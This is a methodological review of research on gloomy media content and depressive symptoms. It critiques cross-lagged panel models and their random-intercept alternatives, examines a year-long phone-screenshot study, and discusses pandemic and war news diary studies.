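The subscript t − 1 means the previous wave of the survey. The coefficient b measures how far symptoms carry over from one wave to the next. The cross-lagged coefficient c measures how much current symptoms differ between people who had the same symptoms at the previous wave but different exposure, and c′ is the equivalent for the path from symptoms to exposure. Usami cites a review of 270 articles in psychology and medicine that looked for two-way relations of this kind. More than 90% of the articles used the model.

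Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that the model can give the wrong answer when people have lasting differences, because one earlier score is a poor guide to a person's usual level. For example, two girls might both score 12 on the CES-D in spring, though one nearly always scores about 12 and the other usually scores 20 but had a good week. By autumn, the second girl will probably be worse again. If girls with high usual symptoms also tend to have more negative feeds, the spring feed will help predict which of the two gets worse, even if feeds have no effect on anyone.

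A small calculation gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose that half of the variance in exposure and half of the variance in symptoms consists of stable differences between people, and that the rest is random fluctuation. The stable levels correlate at 0.3, and neither variable affects the other. Two symptom scores from the same person will then correlate at 0.5, and any exposure score will correlate at 0.15 with any symptom score. With all variables in standard deviations, the cross-lagged coefficient is

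c = (0.15 − 0.15 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.15²) ≈ 0.08

The coefficient in the other direction is also 0.08. In a large enough sample both would be statistically significant, and a researcher would conclude that gloomy feeds and depression worsen each other when neither has any effect. For comparison, Nagata and colleagues found significant coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 for American children's hours on social media. Spurious coefficients could easily be as large as the real ones researchers in this field are looking for.

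Hamaker and colleagues proposed a random-intercept version of the model to avoid this. It first splits each score into three parts:

exposureᵢₜ = average of the whole group at t + stable level of person i + deviationᵢₜ

and likewise for symptoms. The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the deviations:

symptom deviationₜ = b × symptom deviationₜ₋₁ + c × exposure deviationₜ₋₁ + error

exposure deviationₜ = b′ × exposure deviationₜ₋₁ + c′ × symptom deviationₜ₋₁ + error

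The idea resembles person-mean centring, except that the model estimates each person's stable levels as unobserved variables instead of using their observed averages. In the calculation above, the deviations of feeds and symptoms are unrelated, so the model correctly estimates c as zero.

Researchers need at least three waves of data to fit the random-intercept model, which estimates how much people's stable levels on each measure vary and how those levels correlate. Usami's review found that 39% of studies had only two waves. Heffer and colleagues surveyed their Ontario schoolchildren only twice, so nobody can reanalyze that sample with this model. Nagata and colleagues used a within-person model, which keeps stable differences between people from being mistaken for change within a person. The Canadian and American figures for schoolchildren therefore estimate somewhat different quantities,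 which is one more reason not to read them as directly contradictory.

The choice of model often changes the result in real data. Usami fitted both models to six waves of answers from 4,671 Minnesota adolescents about how much smoking they saw in films and how much they smoked themselves. The cross-lagged coefficients differed between the models in size, statistical significance and sign. *Disentangling between- and within-person variation in relationship science* (2024) compared the cross-lagged panel model with its random-intercept version in 1,699 German couples. The first showed depression and relationship satisfaction affecting each other, while the second showed only the path from depression to satisfaction.

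### The dispute over the random intercept

Some researchers would keep the cross-lagged panel model. Orth, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research*, fitted seven models to ten samples of 326 to 8,259 people, using low self-esteem and depression as a test case. The random-intercept model fitted the data better, but the cross-lagged panel model gave more consistent coefficients across samples. They recommend the cross-lagged panel model for questions about differences between people, such as whether people with low self-esteem are at greater risk of depression than people with high self-esteem. They argue that the random-intercept model cannot test this because it reduces the relation between stable levels of self-esteem and depression to a correlation with no direction in time.

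Consistent results across studies are weak evidence that the model estimates cause and effect correctly. In the invented case above, every large sample would give a coefficient close to 0.08, and all of those estimates of the causal effect would be wrong. Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False* (2020) reanalyzed the data that Orth and colleagues had shared, and argued that the model fits those data badly and creates an artificial path from self-esteem to depression. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, used simulated data and found that, under realistic assumptions, the model was very likely to show effects that did not exist and sometimes underestimated effects that did.

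Part of the disagreement is about how people want to use the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.08, even a spurious one, might help a school counselor decide which pupils to check on next term, because pupils with more negative feeds would still tend to have more symptoms later. But a spurious coefficient would not help the counselor decide whether to reduce the negative content in a pupil's feed.

Oliver Lüdtke and Alexander Robitzsch have raised a more serious objection to the random-intercept model. The model assumes that a person's stable level adds the same amount to their score at every wave and is unrelated to the deviations. The effects of real influences may instead build up, as when a temperament draws a teenager a little further into bleak content each year, and the model can't represent this. In simulations, Lüdtke and Robitzsch found that models of this type gave biased estimates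 when the stable influences took a different form from the one assumed. They favor adjusting for measured confounders, and Usami notes that they also see a use for versions of the cross-lagged panel model that include scores from more than one earlier wave.

*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a direct reply to Lucas, makes the same argument. It describes blanket advice to include random intercepts as premature, and adjustment for measured variables as defensible in many settings. That may well be right for a study that has measured the important confounders, but studies of social media content rarely have. A researcher with a donated TikTok history and a short questionnaire usually knows a participant's age and sex but little about temperament, family life or previous episodes of depression, and so cannot adjust for them.

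The random-intercept model also addresses a narrower causal question than its users sometimes suppose, because its coefficient c concerns temporary departures from a person's usual exposure. Suppose a man's feed is full of disasters all year and he scores 5 points higher all year because of it. His exposure never departs from its usual level, so c captures none of the effect on him. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports a related argument from advocates of the older cross-lagged panel model, that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences. They are right about the gap, but the older model doesn't fill it, because it doesn't distinguish this man from people who were gloomy before they used the app. A within-person null result therefore leaves open whether years of bleak content do harm.

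Differences between people that look stable in panel data may not be. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*, respond to simulations in which Bailey and colleagues left changing influences out of the analysis. In those simulations, the random-intercept model estimated stable differences between people that did not exist, but its estimates of the cross-lagged effects were still less biased than those of the cross-lagged panel model.

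Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, are more worried. They reanalyzed a study of self-esteem and problem eating, got contradictory results, and concluded that the reported effects may have been artifacts. They advise researchers to check the model against other analyses, such as one with person-mean centred scores. Person-mean centring is a worthwhile check, but it has a weakness in short panels because a person's deviations from their own average always add up to zero. A score above that average at the first of three waves therefore forces at least one later score below it, whatever the person's feed was like.

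The random-intercept model also gives less precise estimates than the traditional model. *Are Cross-Lagged Effect Estimates Larger in the Traditional Cross-Lagged Panel Model* compared the two in five studies of self-esteem and depression and 14 of school achievement and academic self-concept. In both groups, the random-intercept estimates were smaller and had larger standard errors. A nonsignificant result from this model may therefore mean that there is no effect or only that the panel was too small to detect one, and the confidence interval can help readers judge which. Questionnaire errors add to the problem because the model treats them as changes in the person. Models that separate these errors from real change need at least four waves, and Usami cites a suggestion that they need about ten to be dependable.

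The random-intercept model or simple centring is still the better starting point for testing whether a change in someone's feed precedes a change in their symptoms. Few studies of content have measured enough about their participants to do without one of these methods.

### What "predicts" can mean

When researchers write that exposure "predicts" symptoms, as they often do, they can mean that symptoms are higher in the same period as the exposure, that they are higher afterward, or that they have increased by that later time. Only the last meaning fits the ordinary idea that a gloomy feed makes people more depressed.

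In another example with invented numbers, a man loses his job at the end of the third fortnight of a study and starts reading about layoffs.

| Fortnight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative share of feed | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| CES-D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

His symptoms are 10 points higher in the gloomy fortnights than in the others. They also average 20 in the fortnight after a gloomy one, against 13.3 after an ordinary one. Yet his score never rises from a gloomy fortnight to the next. It rises only after the third fortnight, when his feed was ordinary. His symptoms and the gloom in his feed both stayed high once he was out of work, so a researcher who looked only at the later scores would wrongly conclude that the feed came before the symptoms.

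To study later change, researchers have to account for earlier symptoms. The cross-lagged equations do this by including the previous score. Subtracting that score from both sides of the symptom equation gives

symptomsₜ − symptomsₜ₋₁ = a + (b − 1) × symptomsₜ₋₁ + c × exposureₜ₋₁ + error

The coefficient c is the same as before, so it describes a difference in change as well as a difference in level. If the equation leaves out the previous score, c describes only a difference in level.

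Kelly and colleagues write in their abstract that fluctuations in screen content "predicted subsequent changes" in depression and anxiety. But their model doesn't adjust for earlier symptoms, so it shows that people scored above their own usual level on reports that followed more negative screen content, but not that they had got worse since the previous report.

Some of the exposure also overlapped with the period the symptom questions covered, so the result is partly an association within the same period. Participants filled in the CES-D about every 15 days, and its questions cover the past week, so almost half of the days in each interval fall within the week they describe. Elsewhere, the paper gives the recall period as two weeks, which would include nearly all of the days.

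### The choice of lag

The time between measurements, or lag, also determines what a study can find. The same process can produce a strong coefficient at one lag and almost nothing at another. Suppose that a unit of extra exposure raises symptoms by 0.10 the next day, and that 80% of any rise in exposure or symptoms carries over from each day to the next. The cross-lagged coefficient over k days is then

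0.10 × k × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹

This gives a coefficient of 0.10 over one day, 0.20 over five days, 0.13 over ten and 0.03 over twenty. The coefficient grows at first because the extra exposure keeps adding to symptoms, then shrinks as exposure and symptoms return to normal. A diary study and a monthly panel of the same people could report very different coefficients and both be correct, because they measure effects over different intervals. An annual panel would find essentially no effect of this kind, although it might still detect a slower one.

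Rohrer and Murayama recommend first stating the effect of interest precisely, which will usually determine the lag. They contrast the immediate effect of picking up a smartphone with the effect of a whole day's use on well-being the next day. Researchers need reports within minutes to study the immediate effect, but one report each evening is enough for the next-day effect. Measuring as often as possible and thinning out the data afterward has drawbacks, because people tire of surveys and rating their mood a hundred times a day may worsen it.

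If a video upsets a girl at breakfast and she has recovered by dinner, a study that relates today's exposure to tomorrow's symptoms will miss the effect. A same-day analysis would detect it, but researchers could not easily tell whether the video upset her or she went looking for it because she was already upset. Rohrer and Murayama note that models usually cannot estimate same-period and lagged effects together, and that same-period effects can bias the lagged coefficients.

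An outside event can make negative content appear to predict depression even when a researcher accounts for earlier symptoms. After a death in the family, condolences fill a person's feed within hours, while depression may deepen over weeks. If the researcher adjusts for symptoms on the day of the funeral, the condolences will still appear to predict the later rise in symptoms.

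## A year of phone screenshots and fortnightly symptom reports

Kelly and colleagues had a record of what people saw on their phones, which the surveys of screen time lacked. For a year, software on the phones of 145 American adults took a screenshot every five seconds of use, and about every two weeks the participants answered questions about depressive symptoms and anxiety. The study doesn't separate posts chosen by a ranking system from everything else on the phone.

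The participants were 45 years old on average, and about half were women. Kelly and colleagues recruited them through the survey company Qualtrics and analyzed only people who had supplied both screenshots and questionnaires for at least 15 fortnights. Those people supplied both for 24 fortnights on average. This rule excludes anyone who gave up early, including any who became too depressed to continue. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is also limited to people willing to have their screens captured all day.

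The data come from Stanford University's Human Screenome Project. In *Engagement, Exposure, Exploitation*, a thesis on 217 adults from the same project, Saucedo-Martinez (2026) gives the collection period as June 2020 to November 2021, so the year that Kelly and colleagues analyzed was probably a pandemic year. Of the 217 adults, 132 had notable symptoms (a CES-D score of 16 or more) in at least one fortnight, and 39 did at least half the time.

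The number of screenshots varied widely between participants. Kelly and colleagues report a "daily average" of 772,709 per person, but one screenshot every five seconds gives at most 17,280 a day, so this must be the total for the year. The smallest total was 4,204, or less than six hours of phone use, and the largest was 2,471,180, or more than nine hours a day. The printed model gives no extra weight to days with more screenshots, so a day of brief phone use could count as much as a day of constant use.

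### Four numbers for each day

Kelly and colleagues reduced each person's day to four numbers: the mean and standard deviation of the screenshots' valence, and the same two measures for arousal. The standard deviations measure how varied the day was. Someone who spent the day on maps and email might have a mean valence of 5 with hardly any variation. Someone who alternated between funeral tributes scored at 3 and puppies scored at 7 could have the same mean, but with a standard deviation of 2.

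After standardization, one unit of each measure equals one standard deviation across participants' days. Differences between people accounted for about 41% of the variance in mean arousal and 43% in mean valence. The other 57% of the variance in valence was within people, so a person's daily valence typically differed from their own average by about √0.57, or 0.75 units.

The models for depressive symptoms and anxiety used the same predictors. The table gives the main coefficients in questionnaire points per unit, with standard errors in brackets. Higher valence means more positive content, so a negative valence coefficient means that less positive content went with more symptoms.

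| Predictor | Depressive symptoms (CES-D, 0 to 60) | Anxiety (20 to 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, within person | −0.36 (0.16), p = .028 | 0.01 (0.18), p = .957 |
| Arousal, within person | 0.09 (0.14), p = .551 | −0.33 (0.18), p = .075 |
| Valence × arousal, within person | 0.16 (0.08), p = .044 | 0.22 (0.07), p = .003 |
| Variability of valence, within person | −0.01 (0.15), p = .971 | −0.07 (0.15), p = .670 |
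| Variability of arousal, within person | 0.16 (0.17), p = .345 | 0.26 (0.18), p = .135 |
| Valence, between people | 0.78 (2.28), p = .733 | −0.52 (2.44), p = .833 |
| Arousal, between people | −0.29 (2.97), p = .923 | −1.95 (3.19), p = .542 |

People scored slightly higher for depressive symptoms when the content on their screens was more negative than usual for them. The 95% confidence interval for this association is about −0.68 to −0.04, so the true association could be nearly twice as large as the estimate or close to zero. The variety of a day's content had no detectable association with either outcome.

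The between-person estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable association in either direction. For anxiety, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points lower to 4 points higher per unit of average valence, and the interval for depressive symptoms is about as wide.

### Calm gloom and stirring gloom

The interaction between valence and arousal means that the association with valence depends on how stirring the content was. For depressive symptoms, it is

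slope for valence = −0.36 + 0.16 × arousal deviation

The slope for valence is −0.52 on a day one unit calmer than usual and −0.20 on a day one unit more stirring than usual. If the errors in the two coefficients are unrelated, each slope has a standard error of about 0.18, so the slope on stirring days is indistinguishable from zero. For anxiety, the slope is −0.21 on calm days and 0.23 on stirring ones. These nearly cancel out at average arousal, which is why valence alone showed no association with anxiety.

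Arousal also has its own coefficient, so the slopes don't show which kinds of day went with the highest scores. Adding up the within-person terms gives the predicted difference in score from a person's average day when valence and arousal are each one unit above or below their usual level.

| Content that day | Depressive symptoms | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Negative and calm | +0.43 | +0.54 |
| Negative and stirring | +0.29 | −0.56 |
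| Positive and calm | −0.61 | +0.12 |
| Positive and stirring | −0.11 | −0.10 |

The first row supports Kelly and colleagues' main claim, that negative, calm content was associated with more depressive symptoms and anxiety. For days of positive, stirring content, the model predicts slightly lower anxiety than on an average day. Kelly and colleagues write that such content "predicted lower depressive symptoms but higher anxiety", but anxiety is higher only in comparison with days of negative, stirring content, which have the lowest predicted anxiety.

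Few people would expect that last prediction, that footage of explosions goes with a calm fortnight. The prediction depends heavily on the coefficient for arousal, which was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Anxious people might also avoid frightening material, or the image model might give high arousal scores to images that frighten nobody, such as those from action games.

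Kelly and colleagues suggest that valence matters more on calm days because it is a clearer signal then. Another possibility is that low mood changes what people do with their phones. A depressed woman might lie in bed reading old messages instead of making video calls and looking at friends' photographs. Her screen would show fewer smiling faces and less movement, and the image model would probably score it as gloomier and calmer, even if nothing she read had upset her.

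Each model has 12 coefficients besides the intercept, and the p-values are not corrected for the number of tests. With 24 tests and no real associations, about one result would fall below .05 by chance, and three did. The anxiety interaction (p = .003) would remain significant after a strict correction for the 12 within-person tests (p < .0042), but not after one for all 24 (p < .0021). Neither result for depressive symptoms would remain significant after either correction. Such corrections are conservative when measures are related, and Kelly and colleagues had reasons to expect a result for valence, but the finding about depressive symptoms needs replication before anyone relies on it.

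### Matching days to fortnights

The printed equation relates a person's depression score on a given day to that day's content. But participants filled in the questionnaires every 15.3 days on average, so most days had no score. The researchers don't explain in the methods section how they dealt with this. They could have used a single content value for each report, or copied each report's score to every day of the fortnight it covered.

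The standard errors give a clue. When a model allows each person their own slope, the standard error of the average slope is roughly

SE² ≈ (spread of slopes² + residual² ÷ (rows per person × variance of predictor)) ÷ number of people

where a row is one line of data, and the spread and the residual are standard deviations. For the interaction in the depression model, the spread of slopes is 0.69 and the residual is 5.71. If valence and arousal vary independently within people, the variance of their product is about 0.57 × 0.59 = 0.34. With one row for each of 24 reports, the expected standard error is 0.18. With one row for each of about 360 days, it is 0.07. Kelly and colleagues report 0.08.

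The researchers most likely copied each score across its fortnight. The match doesn't prove this, because a few extreme days could also shrink the standard error. A strong correlation between valence and arousal would not be enough, since even a perfect one would lower the first figure only to 0.13. The researchers have published their code, so others can check whether the scores were copied and fit the model differently.

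If they did copy each fortnight's depression score to every day in it, the results have little to do with "day-to-day fluctuations", although the abstract uses that phrase. A man's screen might be gloomy on Monday and cheerful on Tuesday, but both days would carry the same score. All the evidence therefore comes from comparing one fortnight with another.

Copying also changes the meaning of the coefficient of −0.36, which describes the difference in a fortnight's symptoms associated with a one-unit difference in content on *one* of its days. Much of the variation between days doesn't reflect differences between fortnights, and this pulls the coefficient towards zero. For example, if a third of the variation within people was between fortnights, the coefficient for a one-unit difference lasting the whole fortnight would be −0.36 ÷ ⅓, or about −1.1. Kelly and colleagues don't report that share,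 so the size of the association with a sustained change in content is unknown.

The model also treats each copy of a score as a new observation, although copies add no information about a person. This does not necessarily invalidate the p-values, because the model gives each person their own slope, and the standard error of the average slope therefore depends mainly on how much the slopes differ between people. But the model would count some chance differences between slopes as real, and so overestimate how much people vary.

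### Earlier symptoms and shared trends

Kelly and colleagues' equation leaves out earlier symptom scores, and another analysis from the same research program shows why this matters. *Within-person prediction of depressive symptom change using year-long Screenome data* (Cerit, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 2,002 CES-D reports from 96 adults to predict whether each person's symptoms would worsen, stay stable or improve over the next fortnight.

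Their machine-learning model did this well when "worse" and "better" meant crossing between the CES-D's established severity bands, scoring 0.906 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. It scored 0.755 when they judged change against how much each person's symptoms normally fluctuated. But once the model was given a person's most recent CES-D score, the only other statistically significant predictor was that person's typical level. Without the most recent score, the model missed the most consequential cases of worsening.

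This makes sense if people tend to return to their usual level after an unusually good or bad fortnight. Kelly and colleagues' model allows each person a different usual level, but it doesn't account for the latest score. If someone had a bad two-month spell and looked at gloomier things throughout, all four or so reports would count as evidence of an association with content.

Cerit and colleagues also found patterns of phone use that preceded worsening symptoms, including rising social media use, more fragmented use and changes in overnight activity. These patterns don't measure the emotional character of the content, so they don't show whether including it would improve the predictions.

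Participants' symptoms may also have followed a shared trend. Saucedo-Martinez found that negative moods and thoughts generally declined over the year among the 217 adults. If content also became more cheerful as the pandemic eased, gloomier content and worse symptoms would both cluster in the early months. Comparing each person with their own average doesn't remove such a trend, and Kelly and colleagues' printed equation has no term for time.

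A rough calculation shows how much a trend could matter. With invented figures, let CES-D scores fall steadily by 2 points over the year while valence rises steadily by half a unit. The within-person variance of valence is about 0.57, and the trends alone would produce a coefficient of

(−2 × 0.5 ÷ 12) ÷ 0.57 ≈ −0.15

The 12 comes from the variance of evenly spaced points in time. The trend in this calculation would produce about 40% of the reported −0.36. Symptoms would have to fall by about 5 points to produce all of it, which seems a lot for people who averaged 14, so a steady trend is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shared ups and downs, such as a winter of rising infections and cancelled visits, could also contribute. Saucedo-Martinez included the fortnight as a predictor in a preliminary model of phone use, and Kelly and colleagues could do the same.

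### Stable symptoms, varied slopes

Kelly and colleagues write in their abstract that more of the variance in anxiety and depression lay within people than between them. Their tables suggest the opposite. In the depression model, the standard deviation is 11.38 points for people's usual levels and 5.71 for the unexplained variation within people, so about 80% of the variance in depressive symptoms lay between people. For anxiety, the figures are 11.97 and 4.85, or 86%. Including the within-person variation that the model attributes to content would lower these shares a little, but nowhere near to half. In the discussion, they give 58% as the within-person share for the valence and arousal of content, and they may have applied that result to symptoms by mistake in the abstract.

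The slopes, by contrast, vary widely between people. In the depression model, the slope for valence averages −0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.74. If the slopes are normally distributed, about 58% of people have a slope below zero, meaning they have more symptoms when the content on their screens is gloomier, and the other 42% have fewer. If copied scores have exaggerated the spread, the true majority is larger. It would be 64% if the standard deviation were 1, for example.

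Kelly and colleagues suggest that phones could alert users when negative content builds up during the day, especially if that content is also calm. By their own estimates, however, the association runs in the opposite direction for roughly two in five people. An alert system would first need to identify which group a user belonged to, and 24 reports a year provide little data for doing so.

### What was on the screens

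The screenshots include text messages, games and email as well as feeds. According to Saucedo-Martinez, members of a Stanford laboratory sorted 7,819 apps from the project's data and classed 193 as social media, though people used some apps far more than others.

A smaller study from the same project measured the time. Cerit, Lee and colleagues, in *Person-Specific Analyses of Smartphone Use and Mental Health*, analyzed a year of screenshots from five women, 6.7 million in all, and 123 fortnightly surveys. They picked the five at random from 36 people who had answered at least 20 surveys, reported clinically significant symptoms at least once and used their phones for about three hours a day or more, a threshold they set close to the national average.

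| Participant | Age | Phone use per day | Social apps per day | Correlation between phone use and mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 3.0 hours | 25 minutes | 0.82 (p = .01) |
| B | 22 | 4.2 hours | 22 minutes | 0.82 (p = .02) |
| C | 37 | 4.2 hours | 9 minutes | 0.92 (p = .03) |
| D | 20 | 4.2 hours | None | 0.82 (p = .008) |
| E | 24 | 9.6 hours | None | 0.78 (p = .35) |

Social apps took up at most 14% of anyone's phone time, and two of the women never opened one. The researchers used Google's app categories, which probably leave out video apps with feeds, such as YouTube, and five people are too few to represent Kelly and colleagues' 145 participants. Still, if those participants were at all similar, most of the content behind their results did not come from social media. The negative content recorded in a fortnight might be anxious texts from a sister or a long correspondence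 with an insurer.

The five-person study measured total and social screen time, the number and length of sessions, the number of different apps, and how often each woman switched between them. It did not score the emotional content of the screens. The researchers compared the phone measures with depressive symptoms, anxiety, inattention, hyperactivity and happiness using canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combination of phone measures and the weighted combination of mental health measures that correlate most strongly with each other. They did this separately for each woman.

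The mixtures differed from woman to woman. For participant B, long sessions with little switching were associated with more depressive symptoms and less happiness. For participant A, short, frequent sessions were associated with less anxiety but also less happiness. Time on social apps had the largest weight only for participant C. More of it was associated with more depressive symptoms, although she averaged just nine minutes a day.

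Cerit and colleagues describe these within-person correlations as among the strongest in the literature, but their method searches for the largest correlation. With 11 measures and only 20 to 27 surveys per woman, it would find a large one in almost any data. Participant E's correlation was 0.78, yet when the researchers randomly shuffled the data, they got one at least that large about a third of the time. The other four correlations passed this test, but shuffling also removes the gradual drift in people's habits and moods. Two measures that each drift over a year can correlate strongly by chance, so the p-values are probably too low.

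The study also makes it unclear which kind of anxiety Kelly and colleagues measured. Both papers describe a 20-item form of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory and quote the items "I am tense" and "I am worried". Cerit and colleagues call it the state form, which measures current anxiety, while Kelly and colleagues call it the trait form, which measures a general tendency to be anxious. If the project used the state form, participants' answers may describe how they felt while filling in the survey rather than how anxious they had been during the preceding fortnight of screenshots.

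## Distressing news and symptoms from day to day

Kelly and colleagues' fortnightly reports were too infrequent to show how symptoms change from day to day, and their screenshots combined news with everything else on the phone. Psychologists who study distressing news have mostly used daily diaries, which can track these changes. But participants in these studies describe their own exposure, so nobody knows what they actually saw or whether a ranking system selected it.

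### Pandemic news and same-day symptoms

*Doomscrolling during COVID-19* (Price, Legrand and colleagues, 2021) followed 61 people aged 18 to 20 in Vermont for 30 days from April 2020. The researchers had recruited them before the pandemic for research on childhood maltreatment, which about two thirds had experienced. Each evening, participants rated their depressive symptoms for that day on the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. They also answered "How did you get any news about the coronavirus today?" by ticking sources such as social media, television and newspapers.

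The researchers reduced each day's answers to whether a participant had seen coronavirus news on social media and whether they had seen it in traditional media. This measure therefore did not distinguish a glimpse of one post from four hours of reading, or good news from bad. Participants returned 1,117 daily reports, 61% of the possible total, and had seen coronavirus news on social media on 45% of those days.

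Symptoms were higher on days with social media news, but the difference depended on how much maltreatment a person had suffered. From the coefficients in the paper, it is

difference in PHQ-9 score = −0.96 + 0.03 × maltreatment score

The difference is about 0.4 points at the average maltreatment score of 44, 0.9 points at one standard deviation above the average, and −0.2 points at one standard deviation below. These figures are approximate because the paper rounds the coefficient to 0.03 (p = .035). Price and colleagues report an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, which would be nearly 3 points given the spread of scores at the start of the study, but their coefficients don't appear to support an effect that large.

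These findings all concern news and symptoms on the same day, so the low mood may have come first. The model adjusts for symptoms at the start but doesn't centre each person's news use on their own average, so lasting differences between people may contribute to the result.

Those initial symptoms predicted how often people got news from social media. Each additional point on the first PHQ-9 was associated with 0.58 more days of social media news. The average participant reported about eight such days, and a person whose PHQ-9 score was one standard deviation above average reported nearly four more. This is consistent with reverse causation, but a lasting tendency to worry could also explain both the symptoms and the news use.

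Symptoms fell by about 1.5 points over the 30 days, and the number of days on which a person saw coronavirus news did not predict how much their symptoms changed. If each day of news had a lasting effect, the two should have been related, although a sample of 61 could have missed a small effect.

### Worry and hopelessness the next day

*The Mental Health Impact of Daily News Exposure During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Kellerman, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study, looked at the following day. It followed 546 American students for eight weeks each, between April 2020 and January 2021. Five times a day, at random moments, a phone app prompted the students to rate how worried and how hopeless they felt right then, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about the outbreak, from 0 to 5. At night they answered "How frequently did you see or read news or media about coronavirus today?",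 also from 0 to 5, and rated how optimistic they felt about the outbreak.

The researchers averaged each day's answers and compared each student with their own usual level. On days when students saw more coronavirus news than usual, they were both more worried and more optimistic about the virus. Both may have risen because the question did not separate bad news, such as full hospitals, from good news, such as a promising vaccine. The next day, students were still more worried but no longer significantly more optimistic (p = .48).

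The study tested general worry and hopelessness only on the day after the news. General worry was higher, even after the model accounted for worry and optimism about the virus (p = .001). Hopelessness was not directly associated with the news (p = .26), and the hopelessness question measured a momentary feeling, not depressive symptoms.

Neither study tested whether a bad day leads to more news exposure the next day. Kellerman and colleagues leave this question to future research, in which participants would need to report their news exposure several times a day. Their existing data could still show whether hopelessness on Monday predicts news exposure on Tuesday.

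### The proposed route from news to low mood

Kellerman and colleagues proposed that news affects people in stages. For example, a student reads that the local hospital is full and starts to worry about the virus. The worry then spreads to her exams, her grandmother and her chances of finding a job, until she feels that nothing will get better. The researchers cite a 1997 experiment that supports part of this, in which brief negative television bulletins made people more likely to imagine the worst about personal worries unrelated to the news.

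Sharpe, Tyndall and colleagues, in *The Influence of Doomscrolling on Mental Health*, describe two processes that could keep this going. Distressing posts may set off rumination, which is repetitive, passive negative thinking. People who find uncertainty hard to bear may also keep checking the news for reassurance and find more to worry about.

To test the route through worry, Kellerman and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which multiplies two coefficients:

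indirect effect = (news → worry about the virus) × (worry about the virus → hopelessness)

For next-day hopelessness, the product was 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.015), and for next-day general worry it was 0.026 (0.021 to 0.031). The estimates are precise but tiny. Through this route, a student who went from no coronavirus news to the maximum would score 0.06 points higher on the 0-to-10 hopelessness scale the next day.

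An indirect effect can be statistically significant even if news has no effect on anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the severity of the local outbreak correlates at 0.3 with both a student's news exposure and her worry, and that news does not affect worry. News and worry will still correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If worry predicts next-day hopelessness with a standardised coefficient of 0.1, the estimated indirect effect will be 0.009. The actual result is also about 0.009 when converted to the same units using the reported variation within students.

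The order of events is also uncertain. The first version of the analysis used news and worry from the same day, so a student who woke up anxious and then read the news would count as evidence that news causes worry. A second version used the previous day's news, and the indirect effect on hopelessness was again 0.012. This version is better because the news came first, but the models as described don't adjust for the previous day's worry or hopelessness. A student who was anxious on Monday could read more news that day and also worry more on Tuesday because of the earlier anxiety.

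The data fit the proposed route from news to worry to hopelessness. Students worried more about the virus around days with more news, and they were more hopeless on days when they worried more. To show that reading the news set off this sequence, researchers would need an experiment that varied the news students read.

### Bad news or a bad day

A surge in infections can fill a student's feed with alarming posts and also lower her mood directly, by making her roommate ill or closing her campus. The two pandemic studies do little to rule out this direct effect as an explanation. Price and colleagues included a steady trend over the month, which cannot capture a sudden change on a single day. Kellerman and colleagues report that the same students were more anxious about the virus on days when their state announced more new cases, but did not include case numbers in the news analysis. Including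 them would have helped, though it could also have removed part of the effect of news, since most people learn the numbers from the news.

In the Vermont study, news from television, newspapers and other traditional sources had no association with symptoms. This counts against grim days in the pandemic as the whole explanation. If such days had simply raised both news use and symptoms, traditional news should have shown some of the same pattern as social media. That pattern could still be missing, though, if people watched the evening news out of habit but turned to social media when they were upset.

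In *Psychological well-being in Europe after the outbreak of war in Ukraine*, Scharbert, Humberg and colleagues (2024) had 1,341 people in 17 countries report their well-being up to four times a day around the time of the Russian invasion. Well-being dropped by about 0.2 standard deviations on the day of the invasion. It was also lower on days when people around the world posted more tweets containing the word "Ukraine", and the previous day's tweet count gave a similar result. But the count was the same for every participant and rose and fell with the war, so it measures how prominent the war was online rather than what any participant saw.

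Researchers in Israel tried more directly to separate news exposure from direct experience of events. In *Media News Engagement and Parent–Child Well-being during Regional Conflict*, Dann and Gueron-Sela (2026) surveyed 193 parents of young children every evening for a week in early 2024. Parents rated how much time they had spent on news from each of several sources, including social media posts about the war. They also reported whether they or their child had experienced a war-related event that day, such as a rocket alarm, and rated six feelings, including fear and sadness, which were combined into a score from 6 to 30.

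With direct events held constant, negative feelings were 0.42 points higher (standard error 0.05) for each extra step on the news scale, such as from 15–30 minutes of radio to 30–60 minutes. The association with news therefore does not simply reflect days with a rocket alarm nearby. A direct event was associated with a 3.70-point increase, equivalent to about nine steps on the news scale. Parents who generally followed more news did not feel detectably worse than other parents. But the single yes-or-no question about direct events did not distinguish one distant siren from a night in a shelter, and frightened parents may have checked the news more often. The study also measured only that day's mood and did not follow depressive symptoms.

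Clark, Kellerman and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of bad news in *Real-Time Exposure to Negative News Media and Suicidal Ideation Intensity*. They questioned 31 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 24 in Tennessee three times a day for 28 days. Suicidal thoughts were slightly more intense in the hours after participants had seen negative news about LGBTQ+ people, but other negative news showed no significant association. If low mood simply made people notice or remember bad news, both kinds should have shown the association. With 31 participants, however, the study could easily have missed a weaker association for other negative news.

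Personal relevance also mattered in an earlier diary study, *Is the news making us unhappy?* (de Hoog and Verboon, 2020). Its 63 participants reported on news and their mood five times a day for ten days. They felt worse when they perceived the news as more negative, and the strength of this association depended on how relevant the news was to them.

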